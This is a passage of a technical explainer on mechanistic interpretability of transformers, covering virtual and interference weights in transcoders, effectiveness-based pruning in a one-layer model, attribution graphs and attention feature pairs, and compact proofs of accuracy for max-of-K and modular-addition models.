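Neuron weights are also quick to examine. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) computes the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights. This takes less than a minute for a whole model, whereas collecting the text that activates each neuron most and least took about 25 hours. Some categories of neuron are defined by output weights alone. Entropy neurons, for example, write in directions that do not correspond to any output token. All of these categories need a threshold or some adaptation to gated neurons, so the weights alone do not determine which neurons belong in them.

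The approximation covers only strong activations, which is also where neurons are easiest to interpret. In an automated test, neurons were about as consistent in meaning as transcoder features when Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled text from the top of each neuron's activation range, but did noticeably worse when they sampled from the whole range. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to several concepts. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner feature for "red", which could not have been found from any single neuron's weights.

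## Virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a one-layer transformer

Two transcoder features have a virtual weight between them even if no text ever activates both. This hardly mattered in the greater-than study, because Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts to choose a few features that were active together. It matters much more to someone who reads the full list of a feature's connections from the largest down, because some of the largest may be interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

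Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem in large models in 2025. In 2026 they identified specific interference weights in a one-layer transformer, where they could remove individual weights and measure the effect.

### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another. Models seem to represent many more than d concepts by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few concepts come up at a time. But features with overlapping directions also have virtual weights between them, whether or not the connection is useful.

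Suppose a network has five features but only two dimensions, and must copy each feature's value from input to output. It can place the five feature directions around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The virtual weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 from a feature to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to each of the other two. The task needs only the five weights of 1, and the other 20 exist because there are too few dimensions.

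The network can remove most of the interference with a bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU, so that one active neighbour no longer affects a feature. If both neighbours are active, however, the feature gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 and becomes active when it should be inactive. This error adds very little to the training loss if the two neighbours rarely occur together in training.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks of this kind, which compute

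x′ = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Here W compresses the features and its transpose expands them again, so W^T W is the table of virtual weights. When each feature was active a quarter of the time, fully trained networks learned the same angles as in the five-feature example.

They also compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained two networks from different random seeds. The weights needed for the task were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one network were independent of those in the other.

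Interference weights are not always small, so researchers cannot remove them just by ignoring small weights. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had useful and interfering weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap by training a network to approximate a random sparse circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

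Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first defines it as the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have in an ideal network with room for every feature. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not make the loss worse. The first definition can split one weight into a useful part and an unwanted part, while the second classifies each weight as a whole. They presented all of this as preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in it.

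Some features would overlap even if a model placed them at random. In a space of 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/16, or 0.06, in absolute value. But 4,096 directions make about 8.4 million pairs, and by chance a few of these would have a cosine above 0.31 or below -0.31.

### Large weights between features that are never active together

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model called 18L. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. It therefore has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and its virtual weight to a later feature adds up the ones written before that feature reads the stream:

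V_ij = e_j · (sum of feature i's decoder vectors for the layers before feature j)

The largest transcoder had 10 million features for 18L and 30 million for Haiku. Thirty million features make about 450 trillion pairs.

One feature in 18L raises the logits of names of games. Some of its largest virtual weights made sense, such as the one connecting it to a feature for Ultimate frisbee, but many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

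To find out how common this was, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that were active on addition prompts, from across the layers of 18L. They computed every virtual weight into and out of these features, and called a weight unused if its two features were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. The smallest weights were mostly unused, but even above the 99.9999th percentile in size, a significant proportion of positive weights were unused.

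The 2026 study of the one-layer transformer attributes this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix to *Circuit Tracing* reports it for 18L. Ameisen and colleagues called it suggestive, because the model might use some of these connections on text outside their sample. When the weight between two features is negative, they may never be active together because one strongly suppresses the other.

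In Haiku, the virtual weights were easier to interpret when the researchers restricted them to one subject, addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 had a positive weight to features for sums ending in 5.

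Such intermediate features are needed because of how a feature combines its inputs. Suppose a feature takes the two numbers as direct inputs, so that each adds a fixed amount to the feature's value before its threshold. The feature's values on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then have the same total as its values on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two values are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too. Such a feature therefore can't detect that a sum is 5 without also responding to some wrong sums. This argument uses no data and holds for any pair of numbers.

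The catalogue of addition features, by contrast, relied on prompts to exclude irrelevant features. It omits, for example, the weight between an addition feature and a feature for legal documents, which could still matter in a text that activates both features.

### Weighting connections by how often they are used

For lists that are not limited to one subject, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. Write a_i for the activation of the earlier feature and a_j for that of the later one. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

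ERA_ij = V_ij · average of (a_i where a_j > 0, and 0 elsewhere)

The average is over all tokens in a dataset. ERA measures how much feature i contributes to feature j through the residual stream, counting only the places where feature j is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so a second version gives more weight to places where feature j is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

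TWERA_ij = V_ij · average of (a_i · a_j) / average of a_j

Here is a made-up case with 1,000 tokens, where feature j is active on 10 of them, always with an activation of 2:

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight to j | Tokens where both are active | Its activation on those tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 | 50 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
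| D | −3 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Feature A has the largest positive weight, but it is never active with feature j, so both measures remove it. For the game-name feature, sorting connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts in the same way, and Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top.

Feature C illustrates a drawback, since it ranks first under both measures although its weight is a sixtieth of A's. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with large TWERA values, so TWERA removes large interference weights but also reorders the remaining weights according to what is active in the data.

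Feature D is a more serious problem. If it suppresses feature j completely, the pair scores zero, just like the irrelevant pair A and j. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, and this suppression helps determine whether the model declines a question or makes up an answer. Filtering by joint activity would tend to discard such a connection.

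ERA and TWERA therefore combine weight-based and activation-based evidence, since each multiplies the virtual weight by a number that comes from running the model on a dataset. A score of zero means only that feature i made no positive or negative contribution to an active feature j in that dataset.

### Graphs for single prompts

Avoiding interference weights was the main reason that the Anthropic team turned to attribution graphs, according to Olah and colleagues. An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the features active on that prompt and the most likely outputs, and each connection has the strength

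a_i · w_ij

where w_ij adds up all the direct routes from feature i to feature j, through the residual stream and through attention heads. A feature that is not active has no node, so a large weight between features that never occur together can't clutter the graph. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position, out of millions.

Even a short prompt can still produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graphs by keeping the nodes and connections that most influenced the output. The pruned graphs typically had a tenth of the nodes and explained about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

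A graph describes both the model and the transcoders. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer in 18L with the largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only half of the test cases, which excluded easy predictions. For each graph, they therefore added the transcoders' errors on that prompt back in as fixed terms. The numbers then match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but the mechanisms may differ. When they changed a feature's activation, the effects in the two models were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged increasingly in later layers.

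Graphs solve the interference problem by showing only some of the connections between features. Two features with no connection in one graph may be strongly connected in another, and suppressed features are missing unless a researcher adds them by hand.

The first graphs also treated each head's attention as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally", which is the main thing to explain about an induction head.

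### Attention scores as pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Suppose that feature m is active at the position that attends and feature n at the position it attends to. If d_m and d_n are their directions, the pair contributes

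a_m a_n · (d_m^T W_QK d_n)

to the attention score. Adding up all the pairs, together with the terms that involve the bias and the error, gives the full score. As with transcoder features, only the activations depend on the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carried each connection in a graph. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoided this growth by connecting features only in neighbouring layers, so that each route passes through at most one head. The drawback is that connections through MLP layers, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear and may depend more on the particular prompt.

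On the Aunt Sally prompt, two kinds of pairs produced the attention. One made the heads attend to names in general, and the other made them attend more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where certain heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

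Getting this effect required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of the other heads was frozen. Those other heads had probably been compensating for the change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do.

When "Aunt Mary" appeared again after "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads attended to "Sue" for two reasons. Features for "Mary" matched features for "the token after Mary", and features for names of aunts matched each other. The QK tables in earlier sections compare one token with another, so they could not distinguish reasons like these.

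Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find heads that check whether two things fit together. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they do not. The pair of features for "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the pair for "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

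A check on the weights supports this account without relying on features. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues suggest matching on average, not for every colour and fruit, and the same limit applies to Elhage and colleagues' test of induction heads. The check also depends on prompts, which the researchers used to find the heads.

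Kamath and colleagues do not generally expect a head to play only the role they observed on one prompt. Their method explains an attention score but not the resulting attention, and a researcher has to pick out the important competing scores by hand.

### A transformer with every virtual weight written out

Testing directly for interference means removing a virtual weight and seeing whether the model gets better or worse. Repeating this for every pair of features in a large model would take too much compute, so Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and four attention heads. They left out layer normalisation and biases, so the paths through the model are exact products of matrices.

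They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for the MLP layer and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. In the table below, the matrix E holds the 4,096 token embeddings and the 1,024 position vectors, and W_enc and W_dec are the transcoder's encoder and decoder matrices.

| Connection | Product | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | W_U E | 21.0 million |
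| Tokens to features | W_enc E | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| Tokens to logits through a head | W_U W_OV E, once per head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens to features through a head | W_enc W_OV E, once per head | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores | E^T W_QK E, once per head | 104.9 million |

The six families contain about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters. Together with the softmax, the features' thresholds and a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the model's output exactly. But training can adjust only the parameters, and changing any parameter changes many virtual weights at once, so removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original model.

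### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured a weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Both are averages over text, in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.

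Effectiveness approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. If a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits, and p the model's probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

Var_p(a) is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If a weight raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be, because such a change doesn't affect the softmax output. This is called a Fisher estimate because the variance can also be computed from the Fisher information matrix of the softmax.

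For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activation of the source. For a token, s is 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. A large weight can be ineffective because its source is rarely active or because its target has a very low probability whenever the source is active.

For the same kind of weight, the change in loss on removal is also exact and cheap to compute:

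log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the next token

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) otherwise

The average of this is the weight's helpfulness. Two made-up weights from the same token show how size can mislead. The averages here cover only the places where that token is present:

| Weight | Probability of the target | How often the target comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
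| 2 | 0.001 | Never | 0.002 | −0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% of the time | 0.08 | +0.065 |

The smaller weight is 40 times as effective. The larger weight is harmful, as any positive weight to a token that never comes next would be, because the logarithm is then negative and nothing offsets it.

For the other families, helpfulness takes much more computation to measure. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it can take a great deal of text to establish even whether it helps or hurts overall. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

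ERA and TWERA resemble effectiveness, and Turner and colleagues found that the measures had quite similar values. The main difference is that effectiveness follows a contribution through to the output, whereas the older measures stop at the next feature. For weights into a feature, effectiveness also compares the feature's activation with and without the weight, so it can detect a weight that keeps the feature inactive.

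### The largest weight from "IN"

The training data includes academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". All three paths through the model score "E" fairly highly, so the model predicts it even though no single path scores it highest. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION", which would make "ACETYLCHOLINATION".

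In the table of direct weights from tokens to logits, the largest entry for "IN" is for "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight can only increase the training loss. Someone using only the table could wrongly conclude that the model has learned to complete a word like "INutions". The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough to keep its probability very small.

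When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead, "T" came first and "E" second. The next few were also endings in capital letters that sound plausible after "IN". "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

Tokens and logits have known meanings, so a badly trained transcoder cannot explain this example. The best explanation is the narrow residual stream. The 16.8 million direct weights between tokens and logits all pass through 256 dimensions, so training cannot set each one separately. If it could, there would be no reason for this weight to be large.

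The two measures also have very different distributions. For "IN", the median virtual weight is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the largest. Effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, with no gap that would separate the weights that matter from those that don't.

### When the largest weights are useful, and when they are not

Large virtual weights are often meaningful. For example, one transcoder feature in the model detects Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its largest negative weights are to pieces of words in the Latin alphabet, such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness hardly changes the list, so a researcher would have understood this feature from its largest weights alone.

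Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list. Some harmful weights remain near the top, mixed with helpful ones, because effectiveness identifies weights that change the predictions, whether for better or worse.

A third feature is active mainly on line breaks in blocks of code, such as lists of Java declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects a token's position. Its weight from the line-break token is small, and its most negative weights come from other whitespace tokens.

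The position weights are misleading because position affects the feature both directly and through the attention heads. Turner and colleagues plotted one contribution against the other across 271 passages and found a slope of −0.993, so the two nearly cancel. Their sum is roughly constant, and its largest value is only about 30% of the feature's threshold.

The feature's main signal comes from attention to earlier code, such as "public" or ");". Line breaks and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this signal, but because of the negative weights, other whitespace needs more of it to activate the feature. These negative weights are among the feature's most effective, but a measure based only on joint activity would tend to miss them because they act by preventing activation, as feature D did in the example above.

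The position weights also differ from the weight to "utions". Each route does pass position information to the feature, and the error comes from reading one route by itself. To find this cancellation without running the model, a researcher would need to know how the heads divide their attention among positions, which the direct weights do not show.

### How much of the table the model needs

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. The middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful weights. The weights at the top were all helpful, and in each family the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size separated helpful from harmful weights much less well.

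They then removed weights from all six families, starting with the least effective, and tested the result on text that they had not used for training:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss was 3.38. An increase of 0.01 lowers the geometric mean of the probability it gives to the correct token by about 1%, and an increase of 0.07 lowers it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every level. When only 1% of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

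Most of the table is therefore unnecessary for ordinary text, but the remainder is still large. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these averages could be noise, although tens of percent still counted as positive when the researchers required the confidence interval to exclude zero. If the sample is representative, a one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful virtual weights.

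Most of them help very little. In the sample, about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The positive total is about 13 times the size of the negative total. But 2.4% of 331 million is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates also assume that removing several weights has an effect equal to the sum of their individual effects, which may not be true.

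Turner and colleagues doubt that a better measure would help much, because pruning by effectiveness already gets close to the share of weights that are helpful. They suspect the problem is the choice of units. For example, a table from tokens to tokens needs a separate entry for every pair, whereas a model may work with groups such as languages or parts of speech. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by training models in which most weights are zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), or by splitting the parameters into components, as the company Goodfire has done.

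### Inputs outside the measured text

Since the model has no layer normalisation, the direct-path weight from "IN" to "utions" adds the same amount to the logit of "utions" whenever the current token is "IN". A claim about this path alone is therefore true for any text. But "IN predicts 'utions'" is a false description of the model on its training text, because other paths outweigh this one there, though they might not in unusual text.

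An unused weight between two features, by contrast, has no effect until something activates its source. Text that combines two subjects never found together in the training data might do this. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that researchers can mostly ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is aligned with human intentions, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

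The effectiveness scores rule out large effects within the sample. Each token's contribution can't be negative, so a weight's effect on any one token is at most its average effect multiplied by the number of tokens. The cutoff for removing 70% of the weights was 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, which multiplied by 537 million tokens is about 0.07 nats. By this estimate, no removed weight had an effect larger than 0.07 nats on any sampled token.

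This limit applies to removing weights one at a time, but pruning removed about 232 million together. The limit also doesn't cover other text. Helpfulness is even less useful for ruling out rare failures, because its positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

The size of a weight is more useful than its effectiveness for making a guarantee about every input. Removing one direct weight from a token to a logit changes that logit by at most the size of the weight, whatever the text. Removing all the weights in this family that are smaller than some number m changes each logit by at most 2m, because only one token and one position are present at a time. Pruning by size did worse on ordinary text, but this limit holds for all text. The limit is useful only when m is small, and half of the weights from "IN" are larger than about a third of the largest.

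## Proofs that cover every input of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to return the largest of K whole numbers. They then used each model's weights to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They chose a task simple enough for such a guarantee to be useful.

### How the model finds the largest number

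The main models take four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention head, 32 dimensions, and no MLP layer, biases or layer normalisation. Each model's answer is the number with the highest logit at the last position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible sequences.

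The model has no MLP layer or layer normalisation, so the path expansion is exact. Each table has only 64 rows and 64 columns. In the QK table, the attention score hardly depends on the number at the last position. It rises by an average of 1.24 for each increase of one in the number attended to, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number below it. The table contains almost nothing else, since its largest singular value is about 620 times the second.

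The OV table copies numbers in the sense that when the head attends fully to a number above about 6, it gives that number a higher logit than any other. Copying can fail for smaller numbers, but all four numbers are 6 or less in only about one sequence in 7,000.

Position and the direct path from the last number to the logits contribute little. Gross and colleagues inferred this from the sizes of the weights and checked it for position with an ablation. Setting the position-dependent part of the QK circuit to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

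The evidence so far shows that the model typically attends most to the largest number and copies it. The score rises by 1.24 on average but could still fall for some pair of neighbouring numbers, and an ablation that leaves average accuracy unchanged could still cause errors on a few sequences.

### Running every input, and a shorter proof

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but each number added to the sequence multiplies the computation by at least 64. For K = 20, Gross and colleagues estimate that this proof would take about 2^148 arithmetic operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3.

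Their first shortcut uses the way attention averages its inputs. Let a_t be the attention score of number t. Let v_t be the logit of one particular wrong answer minus the logit of the right answer when the head attends fully to t, with the direct path's contribution included. The attention weights are positive and share a denominator, so if we ignore position, the right answer beats the wrong one exactly when

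sum over positions of exp(a_t) · v_t < 0

Now take a sequence with two different numbers, x and y, in two of its positions, and let F be the sum over the other positions. The total is F + exp(a_x)v_x + exp(a_y)v_y, which is the average of

F + 2 exp(a_x)v_x and F + 2 exp(a_y)v_y

These are the totals for the sequence with x in both positions and the sequence with y in both positions. If both totals are negative, their average is too, so a model that is right on both sequences must also be right on the mixed one.

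Repeating this argument reduces the problem to sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Gross and colleagues deal with position by assuming the least favourable order and contribution. Their algorithm checks about 180,000 cases for K = 4 and about 1.6 million for K = 20, where there are about 10^36 possible sequences.

The paper calls this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For K = 4, it certifies an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The paper also covers 604 models trained on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 64, the cubic proof certifies 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, in under two minutes.

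The certified figure of 95.3% accounts for every input. The proof establishes that the model is right on certain groups of sequences and counts all the others as wrong, although the model gets most of those right too. The guarantee for the certified groups holds regardless of how often each sequence occurs, but there is no guarantee for inputs chosen only from the other groups.

A mistaken explanation of the model lowers the accuracy that the proof certifies, but it cannot make the result false. The proof has two parts: a theorem that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture, and the result of that calculation for one model's weights. One gap remains because the theorem treats the weights as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them. Gross and colleagues left the rounding errors for later work.

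### A bound worked by hand

A cruder bound shows how the explanation of the model can shorten a proof. Suppose m is the largest number in a sequence and every other number is at least g smaller. Ignore position and the direct path for now, and take three quantities from the weights:

- δ is the smallest rise in attention score from one number to the next.
- A is the smallest margin by which full attention to m puts the logit of m above any other.
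- B is the largest margin by which full attention to a smaller number can put a wrong logit above that of m.

Softmax gives each smaller number at most exp(−δg) times as much attention as m. There are at most K − 1 smaller numbers. If m gets attention w, the right logit therefore exceeds any wrong one by at least

w · (A − (K − 1) · B · exp(−δg))

This is positive, so the right answer must win, whenever

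g > ln((K − 1) · B / A) / δ

In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, typical values are about 7 for A, 43 for B and 1.2 for δ. With K = 4, the right-hand side is about 2.4, so a gap of 3 is enough. If these were the worst values, the formula would cover every sequence in which the other numbers are either equal to the largest or at least 3 below it, which is (62/64)^4, or 88%, of all sequences. With K = 20, the gap must be at least 4, and only (61/64)^20, or 38%, of sequences qualify.

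A real proof has to use the worst values, subtract the largest possible contributions from position and the direct path, and exclude the small numbers that the model doesn't copy reliably. But it can use a different gap for each largest number, as Gross and colleagues do in their shorter proofs. In the model they examined, about 6.9% of sequences had a number inside the gap, and the proof counts all of them as wrong. Finding good gaps can take a lot of computation, but this doesn't lengthen the proof, which only has to check that the chosen gaps work.

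### Shorter proofs and lower certified accuracy

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound. These are some of the results for K = 4, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
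| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic proof | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof using gaps | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for terms that cancel | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Gaps and a simplified QK table | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Gaps and a QK table that is never multiplied out | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about a four-millionth of the work of running every sequence and loses less than 5 percentage points. The proofs below it save much less work and lose much more. The last two take almost as much work as the third at this size, but the work they require grows more slowly as the model gets larger.

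The fourth row shows how much weaker a bound can get when a proof takes the worst case of each term separately. Suppose one term is +5 or −5 depending on the last number, and a second term is always equal in size and opposite in sign. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Moving the predictable part of the first term into the second before taking minimums avoids most of this weakening. Doing so about doubled the certified accuracy.

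The loss also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Several strategies treat the QK table as a single term that depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, certified accuracy was higher for models with a larger ratio between the table's first and second singular values. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this ratio explained about 41% of the variation between models.

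Across different kinds of proof, however, those that rely more on the explanation give weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that replaces more of the model with a short description discards more detail, so its bound can get worse even if the description is good.

### How small leftovers add up

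Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained part of the model to whatever values would do the most damage, instead of to zero or an average. When there are many small errors, the worst case can be much larger than the typical case. If 1,024 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.32, but a proof must allow for 10.24 unless it rules out the possibility that they all have the same sign.

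The QK table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left four matrices that looked like noise. They needed to know how far the product of these four could change one number's attention score relative to another's. The table gives several limits on this change for the same model. The last column compares each limit with the average difference in score between neighbouring numbers, which is about 6.9 before scaling.

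| How the limit is calculated | Limit | Compared with one step between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, without multiplying the matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 400 |

The first row shows that the leftovers are too small to reverse a typical difference between neighbouring numbers. The other limits are larger because they ignore how the matrices align. The largest singular value of a product of matrices equals the product of their largest singular values only if each matrix's strongest output direction is the direction the next matrix amplifies most. Noise rarely lines up this way, but a proof has to rule out the possibility that it does.

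The method in the fourth row needs computation proportional to the number of parameters, which would matter in a large model. In this model, it certified an accuracy of 29%, compared with 64% for a version that multiplied some of the matrices first. The direct path hardly affects the model's answers, but when Gross and colleagues used only singular values to bound its error, the proof certified just 0.0003% of sequences.

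Researchers disagree about whether a loose bound counts against an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it. Gross and colleagues similarly argue that difficulties with proofs are difficulties in understanding networks, so a loose bound suggests a gap in the explanation. Their work on the OV circuit supports this view. They could not bound the circuit efficiently without multiplying out its matrices, and they didn't understand how those matrices copy 64 numbers through 32 dimensions.

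But they also speculate that there may often be no short explanation of why noise does not accumulate. In that case, a bound would be loose more because the proof has to be short and cover the worst case than because of any mistake about the mechanism. The QK leftovers suggest that both views are partly right. When the researchers filled the four matrices with random values of the same size, the limit from multiplying them was about 1.31, so noise would account for most of the real value of 1.85. The excess is about four standard deviations, so some structure remains unexplained. The researchers suspect that errors are larger for larger numbers, where the next-largest number is usually further away and errors do less harm.

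The first row of the table also shows why a loose bound can't refute the explanation by itself. A slightly longer calculation proves that the leftovers are small.

### Modular addition

Addition modulo p, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, has become a standard task for studying networks with MLP layers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They found that it places each number a on several circles, at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. The network then computes the cosine and sine of w(a + b) and scores each possible answer c by

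cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c. On the circle with the smallest angles, the nearest wrong answer scores only about 0.0015 less. Adding the scores from several circles widens the margin, because wrong answers that score well on one circle usually score badly on another.

Each part of this account needed different evidence. The circles are visible in the embedding weights, and the same few frequencies appear in the weights from the neurons to the logits. The researchers had to run the model to establish that the neurons combine the two numbers in the required way. They used ablation to show that the model relied on these frequencies. Removing the main frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing the others did not.

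In this case, activation-based evidence can cover every possible input, since there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers. We can therefore measure the network's accuracy without a proof. A proof is useful here because it tests whether an explanation accounts for that accuracy.

Circles in the embedding do not determine the rest of the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with the same behaviour can use their circles differently. Some follow the method above, which they call the Clock. Others use the Pizza method, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. Writing positions as complex numbers, the midpoint is

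(e^(iwa) + e^(iwb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · e^(iw(a + b)/2)

The angle of the midpoint depends on a + b, which is what the task needs, but its distance from the centre depends on a − b. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and carries almost no signal. A Pizza network should therefore be less certain for some differences between a and b. This pattern in the logits helps distinguish the two methods, which can't be told apart by looking only for circles in the embedding weights.

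The Pizza method also needs to double the midpoint's angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how an MLP layer can do this. With x for the midpoint's angle, the integral over a full circle of phases φ is

∫ ReLU(cos(x − φ)) · cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2x)

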